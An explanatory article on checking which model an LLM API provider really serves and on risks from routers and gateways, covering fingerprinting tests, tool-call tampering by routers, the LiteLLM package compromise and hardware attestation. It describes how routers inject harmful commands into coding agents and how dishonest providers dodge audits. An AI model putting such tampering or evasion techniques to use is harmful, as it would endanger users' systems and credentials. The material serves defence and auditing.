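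A customer may reasonably decide not to worry about such a small loss. The insurer pays for accurate summaries, and if the summaries are just as good with 8-bit storage, the harm is mostly that the insurer has paid for something it didn't get. It should save its effort for changes that make the summaries worse.

### Favourite numbers and favourite tools

Tests of a model's identity can use short answers. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, a language model usually returns one of a few numbers, which differ between models. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) used such differences to fingerprint models. He put ten questions of this kind (a number, a colour, an animal, a coin flip) in four languages to 165 models on OpenRouter, up to 30 times each. For a typical question, a model gave its most common answer 71% of the time. The experiment cost less than $35.

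To compare two endpoints, he calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers to each question and averaged the results:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of each answer at the two endpoints and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the endpoints have no answers in common.

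Bruckner reports an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold the test wrongly rejects 7.3% of honest claims and wrongly accepts 7.3% of false ones. With only eight combinations of question and language, or about 120 requests, the rate is 10.6%. This smaller test is useful as a first check because it needs so few requests, but it is too unreliable to support an accusation, since about one honest provider in ten would fail.

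The true error rate may be higher than the reported one, which Bruckner calculated by comparing two halves of the same model's answers, collected at the same time. When he compared pairs of hosts that claimed to serve the same model, 10 of 34 pairs differed by more than he would expect from one model. Either several of these hosts weren't serving the model they named, or the fingerprint also picks up differences between hosts that were. The false claims in his test were also easy to detect, because an entirely different model answered. The method only works on models that can answer without reasoning first, so he excluded those that always reason.

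Hidden system prompts are a problem for any test based on wording. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, placed system prompts in front of the correct model, as many providers do, and model equality testing reported a substitution 67% of the time. Their own test compares the tools a model chooses instead of the text it writes. For example, they ask it to schedule a meeting and offer three equally suitable calendar tools. They shuffle the order of the tools and keep the descriptions similar, so that the model's choice reflects a preference it learned in training. They present 20 such situations 50 times each and compare how often the model and a trusted copy pick each tool, again using the MMD, with $k$ equal to 1 when two choices match and 0 when they don't.

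With the added system prompts, the tool test raised a false alarm 7% of the time, close to the 5% it was designed to allow. It also told apart all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters. Model equality testing did too, so the tool test's only advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. Both perfect scores are for complete swaps, which are the easiest to detect.

If tests show that the wording has changed but the choice of tools hasn't, the most likely explanation is that the provider is serving the right model with extra instructions. Wang and colleagues found this pattern on commercial hosts, where token counts also suggested that the provider had added a system prompt. The insurer can check for an added prompt by comparing the number of input tokens it sent with the number on its bill. An added instruction to be brief, for instance, could shorten the insurer's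 summaries and leave out facts without any change of model.

### Replaying the answers on a trusted copy

If the model is open-weight, the customer can run its own copy and judge each token the API returned. Karvonen and colleagues call their method Token-DiFR, short for token divergence from reference. Its simplest version works as follows:

1. Send the API a set of prompts at temperature zero and save the answers.
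2. Feed each prompt, together with the API's answer, into the trusted copy. The copy doesn't write anything. In a single pass, it computes a score for every possible token at every position in the answer.
3. At each position, subtract the score of the token the API returned from the highest score.
4. Average the differences over all positions, after capping extreme values.

If $\ell_t(i)$ is the trusted copy's score for token $i$ at position $t$, and $y_t$ is the token the API returned, the difference is

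$$\delta_t = \max_i \ell_t(i) - \ell_t(y_t)$$

This measure is zero when the trusted copy would have chosen the same token. It is small when rounding decided between two nearly tied tokens, and large when the trusted copy scores the token poorly. Because the copy always reads the API's text up to that point, one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. It would if the tester compared two finished answers. Reading text in one pass is also several times faster than generating it.

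The method can also test answers at ordinary temperatures if the provider cooperates. At these temperatures, a model chooses tokens using random numbers computed from a starting value called a seed. If the customer knows the seed and how the provider uses it, the trusted copy can repeat the same random draws. More than 98% of tokens then matched between honest copies. With shared seeds at a temperature of 1, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens, with a score above 0.999 (0.5 would be chance). This doesn't show that 300 tokens are enough at temperature zero. When the tester allowed only 1% false alarms, detection took closer to 1,000 tokens for one model. A subtler change, storing only the model's working memory of the conversation at 8-bit precision, took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect.

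In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used the temperature-zero version to test five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. For comparison, they ran the model themselves at several precisions. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model and SiliconFlow's to those of an 8-bit one, as each company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. But Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A customer who saw only the scores might have attributed it to quantization.

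A dishonest provider can defeat the temperature-zero test by running the right model only for requests at that temperature. Most customers use a higher temperature, so it would still save money on nearly all of its traffic. The insurer can make this harder by running its summaries at temperature zero too, if they are good enough at that setting.

If an API returns log probabilities, customers can make a finer comparison, because log probabilities can change even when the chosen token doesn't. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software-only method. However, a provider can stop returning log probabilities, and they also vary a little between chips and software versions, so the customer has to allow for small differences. In Activation-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal activations with each answer. This method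 detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. But the provider has to modify its system to produce the record, which shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model generated it. Attestation by secure hardware also requires the provider's cooperation.

The developer of an open-weight model is well placed to run such tests for everyone. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed Kimi K2, has published checks of hosts that serve the model. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some hosts' tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version. The measure was coarse, and a faulty program for reading tool calls could lower the score as easily as a cheaper model could. The cause may not matter much to a customer choosing a host. Public comparisons also give honest hosts a reason to fix their mistakes, although a developer that sells access to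 its own model isn't a neutral judge of its competitors.

### When only some requests go elsewhere

So far the provider has swapped the model for every request. Suppose instead that it diverts 5% of the insurer's requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model. With 40,000 claims a year, the cheaper model would summarise about 2,000 of them. If the insurer audits 60 requests, the chance that all of them reach the right model is

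$$(1 - 0.05)^{60} \approx 0.046$$

or about 5%. Sixty requests will therefore almost certainly include a diverted one, and on average they will include three. But the insurer also has to recognise it. If only one diverted answer in five looks wrong to the test, the chance of catching nothing in 60 requests rises to $0.99^{60}$, or about 55%.

Tests that compare whole collections of answers do much worse, because the 57 genuine answers bury the other three. If a share $\rho$ of the answers comes from a substitute $R$ and the rest from the right model $P$, the squared MMD becomes

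$$\text{MMD}^2\big(P,\,(1-\rho)P + \rho R\big) = \rho^2\,\text{MMD}^2(P,R)$$

When 5% of the answers come from a substitute model, the difference the test measures is 1/400 of its value for a complete swap. Cai and colleagues saw this effect with two large Llama models. When a quantized version supplied 20% of the answers, model equality testing reported a difference about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest provider.

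A better approach is to look for individual answers that the named model would be unlikely to write. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published such a test this October. It needs only text from the API, but the tester must have the model's weights. The trusted copy reads each answer and calculates how surprising its tokens are:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

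Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (the negative logarithm of its probability), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of that surprise under the model's distribution at that point. A typical answer scores near zero.

An honest provider's undocumented settings tend to shift all the scores together, whereas diversion adds a few answers with very high scores. The test therefore cancels out the common shift by finding the temperature at which the batch's scores are centred on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the limit for this count, the tester runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and uses the highest resulting limit.

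Mei and colleagues checked the test on 26 endpoints they considered honest, serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged the worst-affected endpoint in 6.9% of audits. They then replaced some of the Qwen model's answers with a substitute model's. The table shows how often the test detected this with 200 requests when the answers were of ordinary length.

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
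|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an independent host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

These audits raised an alarm only when more than five answers looked unusual. A provider that diverts 5% of the 200 requests to another model diverts about ten, so more than half of those answers have to look unusual to raise the alarm. Answers from another developer's model easily meet this threshold, but answers from the previous version of the same model often don't. Increasing the audit to 400 requests made no difference in the hardest case.

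In a related trial with answers of at most 30 tokens, model equality testing never detected when 10% of requests were diverted to a substitute model, even with the same number of requests and the same set of honest configurations as the competing test. The competing test's developers, who work for TokenRhythm Technologies, made this comparison. No real provider was known to be cheating, so they built the mixtures from the substitutes' real answers and answers they generated locally with the named model.

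Mei and colleagues also found that the short-answer test's results depend heavily on which configurations the tester counts as honest. The developer of Qwen appears to apply a penalty for repeated words on its own endpoint. When they left such penalties out of the honest configurations, the test flagged the developer's endpoint in 27% of audits. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed between 79% and 99% of the time. Qwen endpoints that stored the weights at 4-bit precision nearly always passed, so a customer concerned about quantization would also need Token-DiFR.

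All these calculations assume that the provider diverts requests at random. It might divert them only when its servers are busy, or only for long files, in which case 60 short requests on a quiet morning could all reach the right model. A dishonest provider might also recognise well-known test questions and answer those with the right model. The insurer's best audit prompts are therefore closed claim files that it has never published, sent from its usual account at all hours and in the same mix of lengths as its real work. An audit of 200 requests cost Mei and colleagues less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Claim files are much longer than their prompts, but the cost would probably still be small.

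### Closed models have no public reference

Replaying an answer requires the weights, so a customer can't use Token-DiFR or *API-TAIL* on a closed model such as GPT-5. A customer of a reseller can still use the developer's official API as the reference. Zhang and colleagues did this for the shadow APIs, and Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's API to show that nine OpenAI models could be distinguished by their tool choices in all 36 pairings. If the insurer's summarising model is closed, the insurer can send the same tests through its router and directly to the developer. It should run both sets on the same day and with the same dated model name, because an ordinary update in between could look like a substitution.

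This comparison requires reference answers from the official API. Customers who use a shadow API because the official one isn't available in their country can't easily make the comparison unless a colleague abroad collects those answers for them.

A customer can check the official API only against answers it stored earlier. This comparison can reveal a change, but not its cause or whether the developer served the model it named to begin with. The insurer should therefore collect its reference answers while it is evaluating the model for purchase, so that they represent the quality it agreed to pay for, whatever model produced them.

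Regular testing also needs a stricter threshold than a one-off test. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a year from a provider that never changed anything. If the insurer repeats each failed test on new prompts and acts only when both fail, it can expect a false alarm about every eight years. Even then, it should first ask the provider what has changed.

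## Routers and gateways between the customer and the model

When the insurer sends a claim file through a router, encryption protects the file from outsiders on the network but not from the router. The insurer's application is configured with the router's address, so it opens an encrypted connection to the router. The router decrypts the request, chooses a provider and opens a second encrypted connection to it. The answer comes back the same way. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router therefore holds the whole exchange as plain text while it handles the request. The router doesn't have to break any encryption, because the customer chose it as the destination.

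A router needs this access to replace the customer's key with one the provider accepts, translate between API formats and count tokens for the bill. The same access lets it copy the claim file, add instructions, choose a cheaper model or edit the answer. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* adds that a request often passes through several routers in a row. Each has the same access, but the customer's settings show only the first router.

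### How an altered answer becomes an action

A router that edits a summary can mislead the person who reads it. If software acts on the answer, nobody has to read it at all. Suppose the insurer lets its summarising model set reminders for deadlines it finds in a claim file. The model returns this tool call:

```
{"tool": "set_reminder", "claim": "1042", "date": "2026-11-03"}
```

The router changes one digit and passes on the rest:

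```
{"tool": "set_reminder", "claim": "1042", "date": "2027-11-03"}
```

The claim number is real and the date is valid, so the insurer's program accepts them and sets the reminder a year late. The model made no mistake. The provider's logs would show the right date, and a scan of the weights would find nothing wrong.

Coding agents carry a greater risk because their tool calls can do almost anything on a developer's computer. A router could change the address from which a command downloads an installer, or change one letter in the name of a software package so that the computer installs a malicious lookalike.

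### A test of 428 routers

In *Your Agent Is Mine* (April 2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues reported how often routers do this. They bought access to 28 routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the method. The researchers connected a coding agent to each router inside an isolated environment, gave it programming tasks and executed every tool call the router returned. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it replaced a command or package with one an attacker controlled. They also sent planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service and a cryptocurrency wallet through the routers and watched whether anyone used them.

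| What happened | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The router injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| It did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used the planted cloud credentials | 0 | 17 |
| Someone drained the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study, cautions that the router under test may not have been responsible for the theft. If it passed requests to other routers, any of them could have copied the credentials.

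One of the two conditional routers behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval and the project used the programming language Rust or Go. These conditions work like a backdoor's trigger, but they are in the router's program rather than the model's weights. In an audit of 60 requests, only the last ten could expose the first router, and an audit with claim files would never set off the second. Other routers in the sample may have had conditions that the tests didn't meet, so nine is a minimum.

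The sample provides little evidence about the gateways that large companies buy under contract. The researchers left out enterprise and invitation-only services, and they didn't test well-known routers such as OpenRouter. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran one of two open-source programs. Many of the services belong to the same grey market as the shadow APIs. Even within that market, the result for paid routers is imprecise. If the 28 had been a random sample, finding one bad router among them would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%.

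A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 services with English-language sites that accepted credit cards or PayPal. It found no confirmed injection of malicious code in 3,332 answers to requests about code and software setup. This doesn't contradict the April study. The researchers sent single requests with no agent or credentials behind them, so there was less to attack. Also, if 2% of such services injected code, a sample of 20 would include none of them about two thirds of the time.

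They did find other problems. Four services returned tool calls even though the request had turned tools off, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test. Five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. Account records at one of these five showed that the customer paid for the extra tokens. The service may have added hidden instructions or inflated the count, and a customer can't tell which.

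### When an honest router uses a bad one

Liu and colleagues also studied how seemingly honest routers can expose their customers. They deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Others used it to generate 100 million tokens, in traffic that the researchers could have read. They also set up poorly secured routers as decoys. Strangers found them and built them into their routing chains, which then carried about 2 billion tokens of other people's traffic. That traffic contained 99 credentials from 440 sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

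The people in those sessions had not chosen the researchers' routers. Crosley repeats the study's example of a developer who buys access from a Taobao reseller. That reseller buys from another reseller, who uses OpenRouter, which passes the request to the company running the model. The developer can judge only the first reseller.

In 401 of the 440 sessions, the agent ran commands without asking anyone. This share probably doesn't apply to developers in general, since people whose requests ended up at a decoy were using unusually careless suppliers. But in those 401 sessions, an attacker could have changed a command and the agent would have run it.

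### What coding agents do with an altered answer

In July, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what coding agents do with answers that a router has altered, which a count of bad routers doesn't show. Their paper, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, covers Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The researchers recorded normal runs on three real bug-fixing tasks, then replayed them through their own router and inserted one harmful tool call into each run. They had written 400 such calls, which ran malicious code, introduced bugs, stole private data or installed bad packages.

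The simplest attack replaced the model's whole answer, and the subtlest generated a new answer whose explanation matched the harmful command. No agent blocked a harmful call in any of the attacks.

More cautious settings made no difference. In Claude Code's planning mode, the model is instructed only to read files, but this instruction has no effect on a command that the router adds after the model has answered. Some agents can have a model review commands automatically, but the review requests went through the same router, which could tamper with them too.

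Fu and colleagues did not test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves commands one by one, so the result doesn't show how many harmful commands an attentive developer would catch. The developer would get little warning from the work, because the share of tasks completed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The tests covered three tasks and ran each combination once, but a result of zero in every setting is unlikely to be due to the choice of tasks.

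### The LiteLLM compromise

An organisation can avoid outside routers by running its own, often called a gateway. LiteLLM is a popular open-source program for this, and many people install it from PyPI, the public index of Python software. In March 2026 attackers obtained a token that let them publish LiteLLM packages there. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the token had leaked through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their own software.

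The security company Integrity360 gives the times of the first events on 24 March, in UTC:

- At 10:39 the attackers published version 1.82.7, with malicious code in the gateway program.
- At 10:52 they published version 1.82.8, which added a file that Python runs every time it starts.
- At 11:48 researchers at the company FutureSearch discovered the attack. The added file had accidentally started so many copies of itself that their system crashed.

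PyPI then quarantined both versions, which stopped further downloads, but accounts differ on when. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI puts it at 2 hours and 32 minutes, and NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* dates the quarantine to 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. The 40-minute figure can hardly be right, since it would mean PyPI acted before anyone had discovered the problem. By 16:00, LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages.

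The malware collected passwords and keys from the computer, including cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers. It encrypted these and sent them to a domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware also spread through Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers. Reading LiteLLM's source code on GitHub would not have revealed the malware. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* notes that the attackers changed only the packages on PyPI.

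People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally gets 1,700 downloads a minute, and infers from this that 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version. The others had pinned a version, meaning their settings named the exact one to install. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway and everything it needs, were safe because the image also used a pinned version.

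LiteLLM's developers replaced their credentials, hired the security firm Mandiant and stopped publishing new versions until they had rebuilt their release process. They also checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering. Datadog Security Labs advised users to assume that the attackers had every credential on any machine that had installed the package, which meant that removing it was not enough.

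### Dishonest operators and compromised software

A dishonest router and an honest one running malicious software can do the same damage, but different precautions help. To guard against a dishonest operator, the customer needs a reason to trust the company, such as an enforceable contract or a reputation the company would lose. Pinning a version doesn't help there, because the customer doesn't control what the operator runs. Pinning would have protected LiteLLM's users on 24 March, when checking the developers' honesty that morning would have found nothing wrong.

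LiteLLM published the affected versions, the signs of infection and a list of safe releases within days of the compromise. A dishonest operator, by contrast, has a strong incentive to say nothing, so its customers may never learn which data it copied.

Gateway software can also expose keys without anyone tampering with it. Crosley describes a flaw in LiteLLM that let any user with a valid login make the gateway send its provider keys to an address the user chose. The developers released fixes in August 2026, but every stable release before then had the flaw. An insurer that avoided the malware in March by pinning a clean version would still have the flaw if it had not updated since.

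### Fewer routers, fixed versions and separate keys

Calling the provider directly removes the router's access altogether, though the insurer would still have to trust the provider. The insurer would also lose the convenience of one account for many models, and it would have to write its own code for switching to another provider during an outage. For a single summarising model, these drawbacks seem minor.

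If the insurer needs several providers, it can run its own gateway. It should install from a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that refuses any package published within the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM versions, but cooldowns work only because other people install new packages sooner and report problems. Urgent security fixes have to bypass the delay, so someone must still follow security announcements.

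Each application should have its own key, with a spending limit and access only to the models it needs. If someone steals the key for claim summaries, the insurer can cancel it without interrupting other work, and the spending limit caps what the thief can spend. The insurer should also keep passwords and unrelated keys out of prompts and files an agent can read. These measures don't stop a router from reading the claim files it handles.

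### Blocking, screening and logging

A customer that keeps using a router can check the router's answers before acting on them. Liu and colleagues tested three defences that need no help from the router or provider. The first blocks commands that download from sites or install packages that aren't on an approved list. The second scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as risky commands or unusually random text. The third is an append-only log, in which nobody can change or delete earlier entries. The table shows the results as Crosley reports them.

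| | Blocking unapproved commands | Screening for suspicious features | Append-only log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered commands caught | 100% | 89.0% | none; records them |
| Swapped package names caught | 100% | 50.0% | none; records them |
| Attacks that wait for a condition caught | not measured | 50.9% | none; records them |
| False alarms | 1.0% | 6.7% | none |
| Storage | – | – | about 1.26 KB per entry |

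At these rates, an agent that runs 1,000 harmless commands a day would trigger about 10 false alarms from the approved list and 67 from screening. When the researchers limited screening to a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 43.5% of altered commands and almost no swapped package names.

The perfect blocking scores come from tests on attacks that the researchers generated themselves. In a second test, an attacker who knew about the list succeeded every time, either by using an approved site or by running a script already on the computer.

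A similar list did much worse in the July study, where it blocked only 31% to 44% of the harmful calls. Those calls were more varied. Of the 400, 123 created or edited a file instead of running a command. An approved list checks web addresses and package names, so it misses a bug in a file that contains neither. The list also interrupted normal work, since 30% to 44% of the calls it blocked were harmless.

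Fu and colleagues also had a second model review each call over a direct connection that bypassed the router. This stopped 39% to 64% of the harmful calls, depending on the reviewing model and the type of attack. With the worst reviewer, about half of the blocked calls were harmless. A review is a useful addition to an approved list, but it requires extra model calls and still lets through a large share of attacks.

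The insurer's summarising application runs no commands, so it can use narrower rules. Its program could reject any reminder set more than 60 days ahead. That rule would have blocked the reminder for 2027, but not one whose date a router had moved by only a week.

A log is most useful after something has gone wrong. If the insurer learns that its router was compromised for three days, the log shows which claim files passed through the router in that time and which policyholders to warn. At the entry size measured in the study, 40,000 entries a year would take up about 50 MB, though entries that include whole claim files would be far larger. The insurer must keep the log where the router can't reach it and protect it as carefully as the claim files.

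None of these defences can prove that an answer is the one the model gave, because the customer never sees the original. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that providers sign the parts of an answer that software acts on, so that a program on the customer's computer can check them before they are used. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that did this. A signature would expose an altered reminder, but it would not stop the router from reading the claim file on its way to the provider.

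## Proving what ran with secure hardware and cryptography

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from everyone else who uses the machine, including its operator. If a router ran inside one, its operator could not read or change the insurer's claim files as they passed through. The same protection would apply if a host ran the model inside one. The insurer would still need evidence that the program runs in such an environment, which the hardware provides through attestation, a signed statement of which program is running.

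### How attestation works

The details differ between manufacturers, but the steps are much the same:

1. When the machine loads the program, the processor computes a hash of it, called the measurement. Any change to the program changes the measurement.
2. The program creates a pair of keys for encrypted connections. The private key never leaves the trusted execution environment.
3. The insurer's software connects and sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before.
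4. The processor signs a statement that contains the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the program's public key. The signature traces back to the manufacturer.
5. The insurer's software checks the signature and then three equalities:

$$m = m^*, \qquad n' = n, \qquad h = H(k)$$

Here $m$ is the measurement in the statement, and $m^*$ is the one the insurer expects. $n'$ is the nonce in the statement, and $n$ is the one the insurer sent. The last check compares $h$, the key hash in the statement, with the hash of $k$, the public key of the connection the insurer is using. The software sends the claim file only if all three checks pass.

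Without the nonce, a provider could save a genuine statement, change the program and keep showing the old statement. The key is needed because the provider could otherwise show a genuine statement from one machine while the insurer's connection ended at another.

### What has to be public

The measurement shows what the program does only if somebody has read the source code, built the program from it and got the same measurement. The developers therefore have to publish the code and a build recipe that gives identical results every time. If they keep the code secret, attestation shows only that the same unknown program is still running. That program could copy every claim file to a log and still pass all three checks.

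The weights are usually too large to load with the program, so they need a separate check. In a design by Cai and colleagues, the processor measures the core of the operating system and its startup files. A small program among those files then verifies the disk, which holds the software that runs the model. That software hashes the weights and makes sure a given model name always goes with the same hash.

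For an open-weight model, the insurer can compute the expected hash from its own download. With a closed model, it has no reference hash to compare against, so a constant hash proves only that the name still refers to the same weights, though a changed hash would expose a silent update. The measurement should also cover the system prompt, chat template and numerical precision, since the right weights can give poor summaries under the wrong settings.

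Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), but according to Intel's documentation, a GPU is not a complete trusted execution environment on its own. It depends on a confidential virtual machine, an isolated system on the main processor, which exchanges keys with the GPU and encrypts the data that passes between them. The customer needs a statement about each part, and Nvidia runs services for checking the statement about the GPU. Chutes, a provider that serves models this way, warns that some services attest only the main processor, so whoever controls the host can still read the weights and data on the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's part of the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult for outsiders to inspect.

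### A router that can't read what it carries

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (June 2026) applies attestation to a router. Its prototype, AEGIS, puts only the code that handles the text into a trusted execution environment on Amazon's cloud. That code decrypts a request, forwards it to the provider and returns the answer, without changing either. Logins, billing and the choice of account stay on an ordinary server, which never receives the text. The list of permitted provider addresses is part of the measured program, so the operator can't send a claim file anywhere else. A small program on the customer's computer checks the attestation before it releases anything.

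The protected code is only 851 lines long, which matters because someone has to read it. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, while the nearest open-source alternative has 10,434 by the same count. To test whether a reviewer would notice tampering, the researchers planted ten faults, one at a time, in a minimal version of the code. The coding agent Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. This is encouraging, although an attacker would presumably hide a fault more carefully.

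They then tried four attacks, first on an ordinary router and then on AEGIS: rewriting a tool call, swapping the name of a software package, making such changes only when a trigger appeared, and searching the traffic for passwords. All four worked on the ordinary router and none worked on AEGIS. The tests checked whether the operator could still read or change the text, so they don't produce a detection rate that a cleverer attack might lower. The results depend on the hardware being sound and the provider being honest.

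For a small request, AEGIS added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds. The same code took 3.7 milliseconds on an ordinary server, so the protection itself added 2.0 milliseconds. The total delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for a four-megabyte request. Processing even a claim file full of scanned pages would therefore take about a fifth of a second longer, which hardly matters when the model takes several seconds to write a summary.

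The operator still sees the size and timing of the encrypted pieces. When a provider streams an answer a few words at a time, those sizes can reveal the length of each token, and earlier research has reconstructed text from such lengths. The insurer does not need to stream its summaries, and receiving each one whole should reveal little more than its total length. But the provider can still read everything, and AEGIS gives no evidence of which model the provider ran.

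### What confidential inference costs

Running the model itself in a trusted execution environment, known as confidential inference, protects the claim files from the host too. The GPU calculates as fast as before, but moving data to it and giving it instructions takes longer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 15.7 microseconds per instruction on Nvidia's B200 with protection and 3.45 without. The test program needed about 181 instructions for each step of text generation. Protection made a step take 2.41 times as long when the program sent the instructions one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it recorded them and sent them as a single batch.

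This helps explain why published figures for the slowdown vary so much. Asad and Grunseid put the loss of throughput (the text a machine produces per second) at 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in the lower figure, but they report both.

Results on the older H100 fall in between. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) found a loss of 4% to 8%, which shrank as the machine handled more text at once. Cai and colleagues measured a 15% loss of throughput with a single request and 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same tendency on the H200.

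*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports the largest slowdowns for the H100, measured on a machine rented from Google Cloud. For a model with 7 billion parameters, throughput fell by 15% and the first token arrived 22% later. For one with 30 billion, throughput fell by 17% and the first token arrived 28% later. To make up for the 17% loss, a host would need about 21% more machines. If it passed on the whole cost, the insurer would pay roughly a fifth more per summary, which is affordable for files that contain medical reports.

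Several companies offered attested services in 2026. Phala and Chutes sell access to models that run in trusted execution environments, while RedPill and OpenGradient offer attested gateways. Google Cloud rents out confidential machines with an H100 GPU, on which customers can run an open-weight model themselves. A gateway's attestation doesn't cover a model that runs somewhere else, so the insurer should ask whether the signed statements include the GPU and a hash of the weights.

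### Attacks by someone who holds the machine

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks on these environments. In each, the attacker places a small device between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts what it stores there, but the same data always produces the same encrypted text, so someone who watches for long enough can work out some of the data. WireTap and TEE.fail exploit this, while Battering RAM actively interferes with the memory. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, according to a report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). A host that owns the machine has both this control and physical access to the memory.

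The most serious result is the theft of attestation keys. Anyone with such a key can sign an attestation for a program that isn't running in a trusted execution environment. SecurityWeek reports that stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's GPU attestation. A dishonest host could run the model without any protection and still pass every check by the insurer's software.

The manufacturers mostly answered that they had never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel, AMD and Arm all consider such attacks out of scope, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the later attack, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any fix. Nvidia acknowledged the problem, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. In separate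 guidance on the first two attacks, Intel says that some newer processors have a mode that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advises customers to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected.

That advice is sound, but following it requires some of the trust that attestation was supposed to make unnecessary. Secure hardware still protects the insurer against a host's employee who logs in remotely, an intruder, or another customer on the same machine. It offers much less protection against a host that is determined to cheat and keeps the machines in its own building. The insurer is better off if the host rents its machines from a large cloud company, because the host's staff then can't open them. Intel notes that a platform's owner can prove during attestation which machines it controls, so the insurer can ask for that proof.

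Some weaknesses can be exploited without physical access. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw that an administrator could use to tamper with protected systems on some processors. AMD has released or scheduled fixes. Attestation can help because AMD's signed statements include the firmware version, so the insurer's software can reject machines that lack the fix.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

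A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on who holds the machine. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value computed from the weights that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer it then sends a proof that it knows weights $W$ and a random number $r$ for which

$$\text{Commit}(W, r) = C \quad\text{and}\quad f_W(x) = y$$

where $C$ is the published commitment, $x$ the claim file, $y$ the summary and $f_W$ the model's calculation with those weights. The insurer can check the proof without seeing $W$, and a provider that used other weights has no feasible way to produce a valid one. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the proof has to cover the random draws too. Otherwise the provider could generate many summaries and pick the one it liked.

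The insurer also needs a reason to believe that $C$ belongs to the named model. For an open-weight model, the provider can reveal $r$, and anyone with the weights can recompute the commitment. For a closed model, the insurer has to rely on the developer's word. The proof hides the weights from the insurer, but the provider still sees the claim file because it has to read it to summarise it.

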